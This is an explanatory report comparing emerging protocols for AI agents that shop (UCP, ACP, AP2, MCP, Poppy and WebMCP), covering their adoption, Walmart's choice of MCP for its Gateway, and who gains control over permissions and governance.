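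Reports of UCP's adoption differ widely. Shopify (2026) enables UCP for its merchants by default, which would mean a very large number of stores. Rijo's explainer, published in September, counts "just 26" sites that have adopted it. Both can be right only if the smaller count leaves out most Shopify stores, perhaps because it covers sites that set up UCP themselves. That would fit a pattern in which a few large platforms have spread the standard quickly but few individual retailers have chosen to build it.

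### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe published ACP on September 29, 2025, more than three months before UCP. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025), the first release covered checkout and delegated payment, in which the agent gives the store a restricted payment token.

ACP and UCP compete because, to sell through an agent, a store needs one checkout procedure that the store and the agent both understand. ACP initially covered less of the shopping process than UCP, but it had ChatGPT's large audience. Salesforce, whose software runs many online stores, announced support for ACP.

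UCP now seems to be ahead. ACP lost its best-known use when OpenAI phased out Instant Checkout. Stores can still use ACP, but it is hard to tell how many do. *AP2* (2026), part of a guide by the website-scanning company Lumar, explains that stores using ACP don't publish anything a scan could find. ACP's adoption could therefore be larger than it looks.

The clearest sign of UCP's lead is that Stripe, which helped write ACP, joined UCP's governing council in April 2026. Stripe also extended its commerce software to Google's AI Mode and Gemini that spring, according to The Agentic Commerce Frontier's *April 27* (2026). A merchant that sells through Stripe may never have to choose between the two protocols, because Stripe can support both.

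Google's AP2 protocol records a customer's limits and purchases, and an extension lets it work with UCP by attaching those records to a checkout. Lumar judged that AP2 had reached only early pilots by late July. AP2 has gone to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

### What Walmart's choice of MCP settles

Walmart settled how requests reach the Gateway by choosing MCP. Many agent makers already have software that can make MCP tool calls, so they don't need to learn a private Walmart format. Walmart also doesn't have to depend on Anthropic, which gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic founded that group with OpenAI and others as part of the Linux Foundation.

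The protocol is still changing, so the Gateway will need upkeep. The foundation (AAIF) described a revision dated July 28, 2026 that removes sessions, so a server no longer has to track each agent's visit between requests. That should make large systems cheaper to run, including those with as much traffic as Walmart's. The agent's software also identifies itself with every request, but the name it gives doesn't prove who sent the request.

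MCP lets each store define its own tools. Walmart might call its search tool `search_products` and show prices before delivery fees, while another store calls it `find_items` and includes the fees. An AI model can usually work out such differences from the tools' descriptions, but an agent that compares $12.40 with fees to $11.90 without them may pick the more expensive store. Handa argues for UCP on related grounds, saying that agents are hard to train when every store has a different arrangement and that models act more consistently with a shared vocabulary.

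MCP also doesn't determine which agents a store admits. Shopify and Walmart both use it, but they have different rules for admission. Shopify used to require developers to get approval before building shopping agents on its system. It has dropped that requirement, and developers now register a profile for their agent and call a public MCP server (Shopify, 2026). Walmart still requires an invitation. The small agent maker waiting to hear from Walmart is held up by that policy, and a different technical standard wouldn't change it.

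#### Why Walmart can back three standards

Walmart uses MCP, helped develop UCP and is a partner of Poppy, and these choices don't conflict. MCP is one of four ways to carry UCP messages. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* describes MCP tools that follow UCP at every step, from search to order tracking. Walmart could do the same at the Gateway, so its cart and checkout tools would work like those of other UCP stores. Walmart doesn't seem to have announced whether the Gateway's tools already follow UCP.

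An agent could use Poppy before either of them. Any agent could read a `poppy.json` file on Walmart's website to learn that the Gateway exists, what permissions Walmart offers and where the customer signs in. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) reports that Shopify has already helped write an extension that connects Poppy to UCP.

Agent Profiles are the awkward part for Walmart because Poppy also covers what a customer allows an agent to do. The two can work together if Walmart uses Poppy for signing in and keeps its spending limits in the profile. The permissions in Poppy's published example cover kinds of action, such as changing an order, rather than amounts, such as a $100 limit. The customer would still have to set a separate limit at every store.

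Supporting several standards also protects Walmart if one of them fails. If UCP falls out of use, Walmart will have wasted some engineering work but can keep the Gateway. Small stores can't support several standards on their own, but their platforms can do it for them. Besides UCP and Poppy, Shopify's stores support WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the shopper's browser. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) says that most merchants have nothing to install. WebMCP support could be useful for browser agents such as Comet.

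### The case for one open standard

A shared standard helps small companies most. Walmart and Meta can afford to build a private connection to each other, but a shoe store with four employees can't negotiate with every agent maker, nor can a new agent maker with every shoe store. If both followed the same published rules, customers would have more agents and stores to choose from. They could also switch agents more easily, since a new one would already work at the stores they use.

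Safety is another reason to share a standard. A flaw in a common sign-in method affects everyone who uses it, but many more people look for flaws, and a store can copy a tested design instead of inventing its own. Customers would also benefit if "read-only" meant the same thing at every store, because most won't learn each store's permissions separately.

The Agentic Commerce Frontier's *April 21* (2026) compares UCP to HTTP and HTML, the standards behind the web. Companies agreed on those and then competed over search, distribution and ways to make money. The comparison is a good argument for sharing the basic rules, but it also suggests that open standards don't prevent one company from becoming very powerful, as Google did on the web.

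An open standard also can't force a store to accept agents. Amazon joined UCP's council in April 2026 and still blocked Muse in September. Poppy lets a store that adopts it decide which agents to allow, so Amazon could adopt it and still keep Muse out. A standard would at least remove one of Amazon's complaints, since agents that used it would identify themselves.

### Who gains from setting the defaults

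The consultant Mark Neely argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026) that a standard can be free to adopt but expensive to rely on. In his view, the money goes to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. He expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, so the defaults would in effect become the standard.

This is a serious worry about Poppy, though the store and the agent maker share control of the default. The store decides which permissions exist, and the agent asks for some of them. To tell a customer where a package is, Muse only needs to read the order. But Meta could have Muse also request permission to change orders, in case the customer wants that later, and many people would agree without thinking. A rule that agents must start with the narrowest permission for the task would prevent this and match Walmart's requirement that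 agents access only the information they need.

Meta's greatest power over Poppy comes from Muse, which checks for a Poppy file first. Any store that wants to serve Muse's millions of users well therefore has a reason to publish one. Poppy's license lets anyone copy and change the protocol, but a store would gain little from a better version that Muse didn't support. Shopify has similar power among sellers. It turned Poppy on for all its merchants at once, and backers of a rival standard can't match that by persuading sellers one at a time.

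Neely also warns that a company with access to sessions at many stores can learn about demand that no single store sees. Meta can do this through Muse whether or not Muse uses Poppy, because Meta knows where its own agent shops. A shared standard would worsen the problem mainly by making Muse useful at more stores.

Several large companies take part in each standard, which reduces the danger that one company will control everything. Google's UCP, the leading shopping standard, has ten council members, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not OpenAI, one of the largest agent makers. OpenAI joined Poppy, the leading permission standard, on October 9. Google, Anthropic and Amazon may not be Poppy partners, since poppy.md's check on October 11 found no mention of them. Shopify, Stripe and Meta take part in both standards, so they have good reason to keep the two compatible.

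Every member of UCP's council is a company that sells goods, software or payments, and nobody on it represents shoppers. *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a public discussion that Consumer Reports held with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and some of the protocols' designers. The discussion was an attempt to bring consumers' interests in early, but it didn't give consumers a vote.

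Standards bodies that don't sell shopping agents could oversee the shared standards more neutrally. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, and GS1, which manages product barcodes, held a workshop on commerce by AI agents in Zurich in September 2026. W3C's *E-commerce for Humans and AI Agents* (2026), the workshop program, lists Google's presentation of UCP directly after the welcome. Moving the permission rules to such a body seems more urgent than moving the checkout rules. If a checkout standard favors Google, stores will notice and complain, but a customer who has given an agent too much permission may not find out until the agent uses it.
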